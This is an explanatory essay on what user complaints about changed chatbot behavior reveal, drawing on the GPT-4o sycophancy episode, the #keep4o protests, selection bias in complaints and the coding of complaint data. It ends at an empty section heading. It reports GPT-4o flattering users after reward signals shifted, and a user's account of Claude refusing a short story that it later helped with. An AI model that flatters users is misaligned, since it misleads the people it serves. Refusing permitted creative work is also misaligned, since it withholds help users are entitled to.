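# Inferring what users want from complaints about changes in AI model behavior

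## What a complaint about a changed model can mean

In April 2025, vocal users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, complained that its model GPT-4o flattered them. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering, and vocal users complained that it was cold. A company that acted on both complaints in turn would end up with a flattering model again.

The two complaints may not conflict, since different people may have made them. A model can also be friendly without flattering anyone, so both groups could be right about what they saw. And some of the anger in August had little to do with tone. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that OpenAI had withdrawn the older models without warning, and that some users had lost a way of working. To judge what such complaints imply for a model's training, it helps to know what a company can change and what it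 was trying to achieve.

### How a company sets and changes a model's behavior

A chatbot consists of a language model, which produces the text, and the software and instructions around it. Much of the model's manner comes from training, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, and trains it on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored, and the model is adjusted to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written principles,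 and whether users like it.

The weights that training gives to accuracy and user approval matter as much as the scores themselves. Suppose a blunt answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the blunt answer has the higher total, 0.80 to 0.66. At equal weights, the flattering answer is ahead, 0.75 to 0.65, so training starts to favor flattery even though neither answer's scores have changed. OpenAI's early diagnosis of its April 2025 update was similar. It said a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

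A model can go through such training repeatedly and keep its name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. A company can change a model's behavior more quickly by editing the system prompt, a block of instructions that it places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night in April 2025 to reduce the flattery. It began returning to the older version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list another system prompt edit in January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. Models that reason before they answer also have a setting for how long they think, which OpenAI adjusts from time to time to balance quality and speed.

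Routing, in which software selects which of several models answers a message, can also make one product behave in two ways for one person. By October 2025 OpenAI was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant even when the user had selected certain other models. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements, includes an update of 29 October 2026 that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans. For Plus and Pro subscribers, the update changed only the model that can take over once they reach their message limit, so they might see the new style only at the end of a busy session.

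The last case is retirement, when a company withdraws a model from users. In 2026 OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o 15 days' notice, users of GPT-4.5 30 days and users of o3, a reasoning model, 90 days. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued on a newer model, so a user who reopened an old conversation could get replies in a different style.

A model's responses can change because of new training, new instructions, different settings, routing or replacement of the model. These causes look much the same to users because, in each case, the answers are different. Here, "behavior change" means any change users can notice in how a model responds, whatever the cause.

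### What the company is aiming at

An alignment target is the behavior a developer tries to give a model. Its most visible form is a written document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version rests on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is the equivalent for Anthropic's model, Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training.

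A document like OpenAI's Model Spec describes how models should behave, and models fall short of it. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec is zero to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior. It attributes the gap to training, which lags behind the text, sometimes accidentally teaches the opposite, and cannot cover every situation. OpenAI also points out that the Spec helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature," which is useful to anyone reading complaints.

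Reward signals are a second form of the target, which training acts on directly, and they can diverge from the written principles. In April 2025, training on these signals made GPT-4o more flattering, even though OpenAI's written principles already discouraged flattery.

A third form is the default personality, which users get if they haven't changed any settings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. For that reason, there is a fourth form, a setting the user controls. Since December 2025, users have been able to adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains the three options, which are More, Default and Less. OpenAI warns that a saved memory that the user prefers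 serious replies may override a chosen personality, so a user who complains of coldness may be seeing the effect of their own earlier instruction.

A warmth setting is easy to defend, but a flattery setting would be harder because it would encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Anthropic describes sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear, "rather than what is true and helpful." A model can avoid sycophancy and still have a kind tone. In an example from an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks for an opinion of a haiku that breaks the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. The approved reply praises the poem warmly and mentions the pattern. OpenAI marks an equally friendly reply as a violation because it leaves the pattern out.

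How much sycophancy a user encounters also depends on the subject. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its positions when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. The study found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Two users who discuss different subjects with the same unchanged model could therefore honestly give opposite accounts of it.

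### Three senses of "what users want"

A person's stated preference is what they say they want when asked, their revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want, and their considered preference is what they would still want if they knew the relevant facts and had reflected on them. These three can differ. For example, a woman asks her friends to be brutal about her job application, but then sends every later draft to the one friend who praised the first, which suggests that she wants praise. After three rejections, she thinks it over and decides that she would have liked a reader to point out only the two faults she could fix before the deadline.

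A complaint is a stated preference, usually about one thing the change removed or added. A thumbs-up or a cancelled subscription is evidence of a revealed preference. There is some reason to trust choices over words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) ran an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI through written prompts or through choices. As few as two choices were as predictive as a prompt, largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. They were also poor judges of which method worked better. This suggests that the wording of a complaint shouldn't be taken too literally.

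It is a weaker argument for following the clicks, because a good prediction of what the applicant will do next is still that she will choose the friend who praises her. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) adds two objections: that revealed preferences are informative only about choices people encounter, and that it is unclear why they should determine what an AI does. The first objection applies here because someone who has only met a flattering model and a curt one has had no chance to choose a model that is warm and candid.

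A product may also create some of its users' preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those values and should not themselves be the target of alignment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interacting with an AI system also helps form preferences. If so, a year of daily conversation with GPT-4o may have produced some of the demand for it, and a company that measures only user satisfaction cannot tell whether it shaped the preferences it is satisfying.

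All this makes considered preference attractive as a guide, but nobody can observe it directly. The October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, uses the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may mention the possible regret, but it should not treat its guess about the user's eventual view as a decision the user has already made. A company that dismisses complaints on the assumption that users would drop them on reflection is treating its own guess as the decision of millions of people, and some of them notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of posts protesting GPT-4o's removal, quotes a user who compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who says, "No, you don't know what you want."

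### Six things a complaint can report

Even a complaint that states its author's wishes perfectly can be about quite different things. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the complaint reports | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A technical fault | "Since Tuesday it stops halfway through long tables." | A repair |
| A disliked new trait | "I asked for a stew recipe and got a lecture on salt." | New training or instructions; an explanation, if the company intended the trait |
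| A missed old trait | "It used to be silly with my kids' bedtime stories." | The trait's return, by default or as a setting, unless the company had good reason to remove it |
| Loss of choice or notice | "The new one may be fine. You could have told me before Monday." | Advance warning, a choice of models |
| The cost of relearning | "I spent a year polishing forty prompts and now I have to redo them." | A period of overlap, help with the move, fewer changes |
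| The loss of a relationship | "It knew all about my dad. This is a stranger." | Care over how the model is withdrawn, and support for the user |

Each possible meaning of a complaint calls for a different remedy, and the wrong one can be useless. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time at two levels and, by mistake, at the Extended level too. It restored Extended on 4 February. Users who complained during that period that Extended was thinking for less time were right, and research into their values would not have helped them.

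It is hard to tell from outside the company whether a model's behavior is a fault or an intended trait that users dislike. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) complained that Anthropic's newer models had become preachy. Claude had refused to help with a short story in which aliens deliver writings that cast doubt on religious claims, but when Grush entered the same prompts in a new conversation, it helped without comment. The article attributes the change to tighter safety measures after a dispute with the government, which is a guess. Claude's responses in the two conversations are much better evidence than that guess. They still don't show whether Anthropic meant the model to refuse such stories or the refusal was a mistake.

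When users miss a trait of an older model, whether the developer can reasonably restore it depends on the trait. Some users called GPT-4o's successors "cold," "robotic" and "soulless," according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026); others missed GPT-4o's creativity. OpenAI could restore playfulness or a friendly tone without going against its written principles, but restoring uncritical praise would go against them. A user who asks for "warmth" may want a friendly tone or uncritical praise.

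Complaints about losing a choice or having to relearn how to use a model give almost no information about whether the new behavior is worse, because a switch to a better model would cause the same problems. Platformer compares the August 2025 protests to the resistance that the makers of Google Docs expect whenever they move a familiar feature. It proposes months of notice and more user control, neither of which changes how the model is trained.

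A complaint can also come from attachment, an emotional bond with a particular model or persona whose loss feels personal. A new model with the same warm manner may not satisfy someone who has lost the old one. In August 2025, one Reddit user wrote, "4o wasn't just a tool for me," and credited it with helping them through anxiety and depression. Restoring the model would comfort such a user but might also deepen their dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec against behavior that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Users cannot override this section.

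One message can report several of these losses. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 93 of 1,482 posts expressed both a practical dependence on GPT-4o and a bond with it. A demand as short as "bring back 4o" could express any of the six complaints in the table. Within days of the GPT-5 launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the old model back. Since its return would ease all six complaints, users' relief could not show which of them had made people write.

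## Who complains, and when

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 in response to users who had protested its removal. Most ChatGPT users had said nothing. Some of them presumably liked GPT-5 or hadn't noticed the change, and others may have switched to another company's chatbot without complaining. If the users who complain differ from the rest, a company that relies on complaints can draw the wrong conclusion about what its users want, which is called selection bias.

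### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a product gets worse, customers can stop using it (exit) or complain in the hope that the company will improve it (voice). Exit is easy when there is a good substitute. Someone who uses a chatbot to shorten emails can switch to a rival in a minute and has no reason to explain why. Voice takes effort, so it makes most sense for people who would lose a lot by leaving. Loyalty strengthens this tendency because it leads customers to put off leaving while they think they can still change the company's mind. A company therefore hears more from people with strong ties to the product than from those who can easily replace it.

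Only OpenAI offered GPT-4o, so the model's most devoted users had no acceptable alternative. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* uses Hirschman's theory to explain why they protested. Some thought of GPT-4o as an individual whom they could not recreate on another service. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote of a companion. Few posts in the study described moving to a competitor. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found much the same in a larger collection of #keep4o posts on X. Only 2.3% of the posts that were clear enough to interpret were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. But this figure can't show how many users left, because people who had happily switched to Claude had little reason to keep using the hashtag.

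Wu also points out that large organizations can often use contracts and technical resources to protect themselves from a model change, which individuals and small firms usually can't. Public complaints probably underrepresent these large customers, who can take their problems to an account manager.

### Evidence from online reviews

Research on online reviews can go further than research on complaints, because researchers can prompt silent customers to write reviews and see what they say. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, the majority of reviews were at the top of the scale, with some at the bottom and few in between. They found that an important cause was self-selection, because people with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review.

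Ratings change when people have less choice about what to review. In one experiment by Schoenmueller and colleagues, participants who had to review their most recent purchase gave less extreme ratings than those who could pick any past purchase. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* describes a similar experiment with employer reviews, in which voluntary and compulsory reviews had different distributions. Fairly large payments and an appeal to people's wish to help others each reduced the difference.

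Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, tested why moderate opinions are underrepresented in online reviews. They worked with a European travel website that randomly assigned returning customers to get their first email asking for a hotel review one, two, five or nine days after their trip. The experiment covered 189,842 bookings, which led to 35,238 reviews. On the first day, 61% of the reviews from customers who had not yet received the email were extreme (1, 2, 3 or 6 out of 6), compared with 55% of the reviews from customers who had.

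The result fits the explanation that travelers with middling experiences soon forget or lose interest, and a reminder brings them back. If people with strong opinions simply got more out of writing reviews, the email should have made the mix of reviews more extreme. Users of a changed chatbot usually get no such reminder, so someone who finds the new model slightly worse may think about posting and then forget.

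Self-selection can also hide dissatisfaction. Fradkin and Holtz (2021) analyzed an experiment in which Airbnb offered some guests a coupon for reviewing a listing that had no reviews yet. The additional reviews were more negative than those written without a coupon, so the guests who would otherwise have kept quiet were less happy on average. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that users are content.

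Chatbot users are much less likely to post about the chatbot than hotel guests are to review their stay. In the travel experiment, 18.6% of bookings led to a review. Wu's 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts at a time when ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 8 accounts per million users. Each account posted about ten times on average, so counting posts instead of people gives extra weight to those who post most often.

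### From the posters to all users

Suppose 10% of users prefer the old model and are 16 times as likely to post about the change as the other 90% (a response-rate ratio of 16). Weighting each group by its likelihood of posting gives 0.10 × 16 = 1.6 for those who prefer the old model and 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 for the rest, so 1.6/(1.6 + 0.9), or 64%, of posters prefer the old model. A company that took the posters as typical would wrongly conclude that it had upset most of its users. If those who prefer the old model also write four times as many posts each as other posters, they produce 6.4/(6.4 + 0.9), or 88%, of the posts.

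The company sees the 64% and has to work back to the 10%. It can divide the odds among posters by the response-rate ratio. Odds of 64 to 36 are about 1.78, and dividing by 16 gives about 0.11, or one to nine, which is 10%. With a different ratio, the same 64% can give a very different answer.

| Response-rate ratio (users who prefer the old model, compared with the rest) | Share of all users who prefer the old model |
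|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 100 | 2% |

Every row is consistent with the same posts. The company can't tell which row is right by reading more carefully, because the posts contain no information about how many people with each opinion stayed silent.

### Why more posts do not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for this kind of error. The difference between the average opinion of the people in a dataset and the average opinion of the whole population is:

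error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the dataset, σ is the standard deviation of the opinion (a measure of how much people differ), and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between holding the opinion and being in the dataset. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it is exact however people came to be in the dataset, as long as they report their opinions truthfully.

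In the example, the error is 64% minus 10%, or 54 percentage points. With 6,270 posters among 800 million users, f is about 0.0000078 and the square root is about 357. For a yes-or-no opinion that 10% of people hold, σ is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. The correlation must then be 0.54/(357 × 0.3), or about 0.005. The two counts are real, but the 10% and the ratio of 16 are illustrative. A hashtag calling for the old model's return would probably attract an even more one-sided group.

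In the example, the correlation between preferring the old model and posting is only 0.005, mainly because hardly anyone posts. Among users who prefer the old model, about 50 in a million post, compared with 3 in a million of the rest. With so few posters, the correlation could not exceed 0.0084 even if every one of them preferred the old model.

Meng also calculates an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate. Here it is σ² divided by the squared error, or 0.09/0.29, which is about 0.3. The 6,270 posters are therefore less informative about the average than one randomly chosen user. An estimate from one random user would typically be off by 30 points, compared with 54 for the posters.

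An analyst who mistook the posters for a random sample would report that 64% of users preferred the old model, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. If ten times as many people posted and the mix of opinions stayed the same, the margin would shrink to 0.4 points, but the estimate would still be 54 points too high. Meng warns that larger datasets make us more confident in such biased estimates.

Correlations of this size do occur. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and responding to a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

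### Possible corrections

One correction is weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others' so that the sample resembles the population. If the company knew that the response-rate ratio was 16, it could count each poster who prefers the old model as one sixteenth of a person and recover the 10%. Since it doesn't know the ratio, it has to weight by things it can observe, such as country, subscription or hours of use.

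Weighting posters by usage group can correct for heavy users being likelier to post. Suppose 20% of users are heavy users, and 30% of them prefer the old model, compared with 5% of light users. Overall, 10% of users prefer the old model. If heavy users are 16 times likelier to post than light users, they make up 80% of posters, and 25% of posters prefer the old model. Giving heavy users 20% of the total weight and light users 80%, to match their shares of all users, brings the estimate back to 10%. This assumes that, within each group, users who prefer the old model are no likelier to post than those who don't. If they are four times likelier to post, the weighted estimate is 27%.

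Meng also notes that a small error in estimating a very low response rate can give one person an enormous weight. If only a few users in a million post, a handful of people could determine the result.

Multilevel regression with poststratification is a more elaborate method. The analyst uses a statistical model to estimate opinion in many small groups, such as daily users over 50 in Brazil who pay for a subscription, and then averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's share of all users. For groups with few respondents, the model relies more on the pattern in similar groups, so the method handles sparse data better than simple weighting does. It still requires that people who post have similar opinions to people in the same group who don't, which is doubtful when the posts are about the change itself. It also requires details such as age and hours of use, which an account on X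 rarely reveals.

A better approach is to survey a random sample of users, almost none of whom will have complained. If 10% of users prefer the old model and 400 people answer, the margin of error would be about 3 points. But some people will ignore the survey, and if users who prefer the old model are twice as likely to answer, their measured share will be 18%. That error is serious, but much smaller than the error from relying on posts. A sample of current users also leaves out everyone who has quit, so the company would need to contact former users as well.

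A company with a good survey can compare its results with the posts to calculate the response-rate ratio. Meng suggests using what is learned in one study about who responds to guide later, similar studies, as pollsters can after an election. A company could try this with its next controversy, but an organized campaign or heavy news coverage might change the ratio a lot.

### Dislike of the change itself

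Some people object to a change mainly because they prefer whatever they already have, a tendency called status quo bias. A user with a strong status quo bias who had started with GPT-5 might have objected just as much to a switch to GPT-4o. Having to relearn how to use a model can produce the same resistance.

Another possible reason is reactance, the urge to resist a change because someone imposed it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* looked for signs of it in the wording of the protesters' posts. Of the 31 posts that used coercive terms such as "forced" or "imposed," 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Posts with coercive terms were no more likely to express grief or attachment. This pattern fits reactance, but 31 posts is a small number, and some people may simply like political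 language. If reactance is the main cause of a protest, restoring the choice should calm it even if few people then choose the old version.

Facebook's News Feed is a well-known case of a change that users hated at first. Until 5 September 2006, Facebook users had to visit their friends' profiles to see what was new. That day, the company began collecting these updates on one page. By the next day, a protest group on the site had 284,000 members. The following week, Teller reported in Harvard's student newspaper, in *Facebook.com News Feeds Cause Dissent*, that the group had more than 744,000 members, when Facebook had a little over 9 million users. Ingram (2016), in *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*, reports that a member of the News Feed team later recalled about 10% of users threatening to delete their accounts or boycott the site.

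These numbers partly reflect how easily the protest spread. According to a Saylor Academy textbook, the feed showed users which of their friends had joined the group and linked to it. Joining took much less commitment than leaving Facebook. InternetNews' *Facebook Faithful Protest Changes* took the protest as a sign that many users were deeply engaged with the site, as Hirschman's theory would predict.

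Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, apologized and added privacy controls within days, but kept the feed. Overall engagement doubled despite the protest, according to Quartz's *Facebook can thank haters for the success of its news feed*, and by 2016 more than 1.5 billion people were using the feed every day.

The evidence that the protesters were wrong about what they wanted is weak. Facebook opened to the general public later that September, so much of its growth came from people who had never used the old version. Accounts of the feed's success also come largely from the people who built it. Greater use may not have meant that people were more satisfied, and some of the early use may have been curiosity.

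The company had also changed the feed in response to the protest. Some students thought the feed cluttered a simple site, while others felt that it exposed them. *Privacy as information access and illusory control* notes that the feed revealed no more information than before but made it much easier to see. Facebook gave users more control over their privacy and kept the new layout. If complaints about privacy then faded, the new controls may have been the reason, rather than users getting used to the feed. Some people left, including Cameron Lee, who told the Pepperdine Graphic, a student newspaper, that he had stopped using Facebook out of frustration over privacy. Without that interview, his complaint would have gone unrecorded, like those of others who left silently.

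### What fading complaints can mean

Complaints about having to relearn how to use a model should fade among people who keep using the new version, as they rewrite their prompts and get used to its behavior. If the same people still make the same complaint after months of regular use, they probably have a lasting preference. These cases can't be told apart from the total number of complaints, because it also falls when unhappy users leave or give up on complaining. Suppose 1,000 users complain in the first week and 100 of them still complain in the twelfth. The other 900 may have adapted, cancelled their subscriptions or decided that complaining was useless.

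The mix of complainers also changes over time, and complaints can become rarer and angrier even if nobody's opinion of the AI model changes. Brandes and colleagues' model of reviews shows how. Suppose equal numbers of users are mildly and strongly unhappy, and each has a 1% chance of posting on any given day. Every day, 20% of the mildly unhappy users lose interest in posting, but only 5% of the strongly unhappy ones do. On the first day, the two groups write equal numbers of posts. Ten days later, the ratio is (0.95/0.80)¹⁰, or about 5.6 to 1, so strongly unhappy users write 85% of the posts.

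To find out what has happened, a company needs to follow the same people over time and count the ones who leave. It can also compare new users with long-standing ones. People who first used ChatGPT after GPT-5 arrived had no habits from GPT-4o to unlearn, so if they complain that GPT-5 is cold as often as long-standing users do, dislike of change is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The #keep4o posts show how hard it is to interpret timing without this information. In Wu's data, posting rose sharply in August 2025, picked up again around later changes, and was highest around GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026. Surprise can't explain the larger February peak, since OpenAI had announced the retirement in advance. OpenAI had also restored GPT-4o as an option, so users with access could avoid adapting to GPT-5, and the peak doesn't show that six months of GPT-5 had failed to win them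 over. The same committed users may also have been posting more often. Posting declined after the retirement, but Wu's data end on 31 March, about six weeks later, which is too soon to tell a slow adjustment from a lasting preference.

### When a few complainers are right

These calculations are about how many users hold an opinion, but one user can be enough to establish a fault. The users who noticed GPT-5.2's shortened thinking time would still have been right even if 99% of users had noticed nothing. Wu argues that users know how a model performs in their own circumstances, which general benchmarks and internal tests often fail to capture. People who use a model for something unusual may be the only ones able to notice that it has stopped working for that purpose.

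A small group can also suffer most of the harm from a change. Suppose an update makes 99.99% of 800 million users slightly happier but deprives the other 0.01% of help they depended on. Average satisfaction may well rise, even though 80,000 people are seriously worse off. Wu similarly objects to judging a replacement by its average performance, because an update can improve the product for some people and disrupt it for others.

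Complaints can be a good way to find these people, since those who have lost the most often have the strongest reason to speak up. This selection makes the posts useless for measuring overall opinion, but it can help a company notice harm. A company can't rely on complaints alone to find everyone it has hurt, because they will miss people who have already left and people who haven't realized that a model is harming them.

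## What large collections of complaints show

A complaint can alert a company to harm that doesn't show up in its averages, but someone has to find it first, which is hard when a campaign like #keep4o produces more than 60,000 posts in eight months. Complaint mining means collecting complaints and sorting them into categories to learn what is wrong or what users want. Researchers have tried it on the protests over GPT-4o and on messages in which users correct or scold chatbots during ordinary conversations.

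### From posts to percentages

An analyst's choice of source affects the results. Wu searched X for posts with the hashtag #keep4o, an easy way to find thousands of posts about one subject. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, instead collected posts on any subject from 20 Reddit forums about AI companies and their products. They note that earlier studies of public reactions to chatbots, some of which used app reviews, reached mixed conclusions that varied with the platform, period and method.

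Researchers then collect the posts and remove duplicates and advertising, but some complaints have already been deleted. The Reddit collection began with 849,603 posts, of which authors or moderators had deleted about 181,000. If people delete angry posts more often than calm ones, the remaining posts will be calmer than the full set.

Analysts then discard posts that they can't interpret. Wu kept "Bring back 4o!" because it makes a clear demand, but dropped posts that said only "exactly" or consisted of a row of hashtags. This left 57,419 of the 61,846 posts.

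The analyst also needs a codebook, a list of categories with rules for when each applies. Some researchers fix the categories in advance, as in one study of app reviews. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that this can miss unexpected complaints, so they had a language model propose categories from the posts themselves. It produced 4,979, many of them near-duplicates, and the researchers merged these into 236 with a language model's help.

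People or a language model then apply the codebook to every post. To check the results, at least two coders label the same posts independently. Simple agreement can be misleading when a category is rare, because two coders who almost never use it will agree on nearly every post. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between coders, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai's study of #keep4o, had a category for posts in which GPT-4o took the place of human company. The two coders agreed on whether a post belonged in it for 93.6% of posts. But one coder used the category for about 2% of posts and the other for about 8%, so they would have agreed on 90.8% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.936 − 0.908)/(1 − 0.908), or about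 0.3. The coders agreed that most posts didn't belong in the category but often disagreed about which ones did.

Kappa averaged about 0.51 across the study's ten categories. Lai prefers Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to how rare a category is and averaged 0.93.

The last step is counting, and errors in labeling posts can badly distort the counts. Suppose 10% of posts contain a particular complaint, and a language model catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. The measured rate will be 12.5%, which is fairly close. If only 1% of posts contain the complaint, the same error rates will produce a measured rate of almost 6%.

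### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. By 11 August, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, as Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Altman conceded that the company had underestimated how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways," according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. On 12 August, he announced that all paying users would see GPT-4o in their model menu by default. He promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

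Users who selected the restored GPT-4o sometimes got answers from a different model. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic. People who had chosen GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore be switched to another model when they sought that support.

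On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back for "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who wanted more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model, and who preferred GPT-4o's style. Many of them did not consider two weeks plenty of notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers had longer, and could use GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose.

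### What the first protesters wrote

Lai's study covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025, a period that includes both GPT-4o's removal and its return. The coders found relational attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a friend, in 402 posts (27%). They found instrumental dependency, the study's term for reliance on the model as a tool, in 192 (13%).

The detailed counts don't support reading the second figure as evidence that one protester in eight needed GPT-4o for work. Only 55 posts (3.7%) were coded for productivity and one for relying on the model to make decisions, so at least 136 of the 192 posts must have qualified some other way, apparently through a code called "personal relevance." That code covers feeling respected, validated and understood, which is arguably closer to attachment than to work.

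The 27% figure also depends on how the study groups its codes. The coders found 489 posts (33%) that treated GPT-4o as more than a tool. The codebook lists this code under relationships, but the total of 402 relational posts can't include all of them. Counting them all would raise the relational share to at least 33%.

A computer search of Lai's posts for phrases such as "no option" and "forced" found the link between coercive wording and claims about rights. The 72 posts with such phrases were about twice as likely as posts without them to use the language of rights (risk ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.97). The whole difference came from the 31 posts with coercive terms. The other 41 said plainly that users had lost a choice, but were no more likely to mention rights than posts without any of the phrases.

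The analysis may be partly circular. The study says it kept its word lists separate, but its published examples include "removed without consent" as a sign of coercion and "consent" as a sign of a rights claim, so one phrase might have counted as both.

The word list also missed most of the relevant posts, finding only 12% of those in which human coders saw an explicit loss of choice. The study's accuracy figures imply that the coders found about 340 such posts, or 23% of the collection. A company relying on the word list would have put the complaint at 5% and ranked it far below attachment, although the coders found the two almost equally common.

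### Eight months of posts

Wu's collection runs from August 2025 to March 2026, so it also covers the rerouting and the final retirement. About 40% of the posts that could be interpreted gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it.

| Reason | Posts | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 8,403 | 37% |
| Interaction style and response quality | 7,002 | 31% |
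| Users' rights and fair treatment | 6,691 | 29% |
| Lack of an equivalent alternative | 6,448 | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 5,763 | 25% |
| Personalized support and shared history | 2,597 | 11% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could have two reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests interpreting #keep4o as grief driven by attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capabilities. Attachment was the most common reason in Wu's data, but most posts that gave reasons did not mention it. Many people argued that OpenAI had treated its customers unfairly or that nothing else did the job as well.

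Interaction style is the most relevant reason for training because it concerns how the model behaves, but only 749 posts gave it as their sole reason. In 42% of the posts that mentioned style, the other reason was trust or a continuing relationship, so restoring the style alone might not have satisfied those users. The posts also can't establish whether GPT-4o's successors were less empathetic, which requires testing the models.

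Wu separately coded what people demanded. In 46% of the 27,560 posts with a demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted GPT-4o kept or restored. In 21%, they objected to interference with the model's behavior, such as rerouting and new safety restrictions. They asked for compensation or another specific remedy in only 1%.

By this count, only 20% of interpretable posts asked OpenAI to keep or restore GPT-4o, even though the campaign was called #keep4o. The figure is this low because a hashtag alone did not count as a demand under the coding rules, so the post also had to spell the demand out. This rule is sensible, because otherwise every post would have counted as making the same demand. But quoting the figure without the rule would badly misdescribe the campaign.

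The coding needs more checking. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model that the protesters wanted to keep, coded the entire collection. So far, Wu has published a reliability test only for the reasons, which compared one person's coding of 200 posts with that of five language models. Excluding a small "other" category, kappa between the person and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 for personalized support to 0.80 for lack of an equivalent, and was 0.58 for interaction style.

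These figures suggest moderate to good agreement, but Wu gives no separate figure for GPT-4o mini, which may be less accurate than a majority vote of five models. The second, third and fourth reasons in the table are within three percentage points of one another, so a small coding error could change their order. The figures for demands have not been tested even in this way.

### Japanese and English reactions

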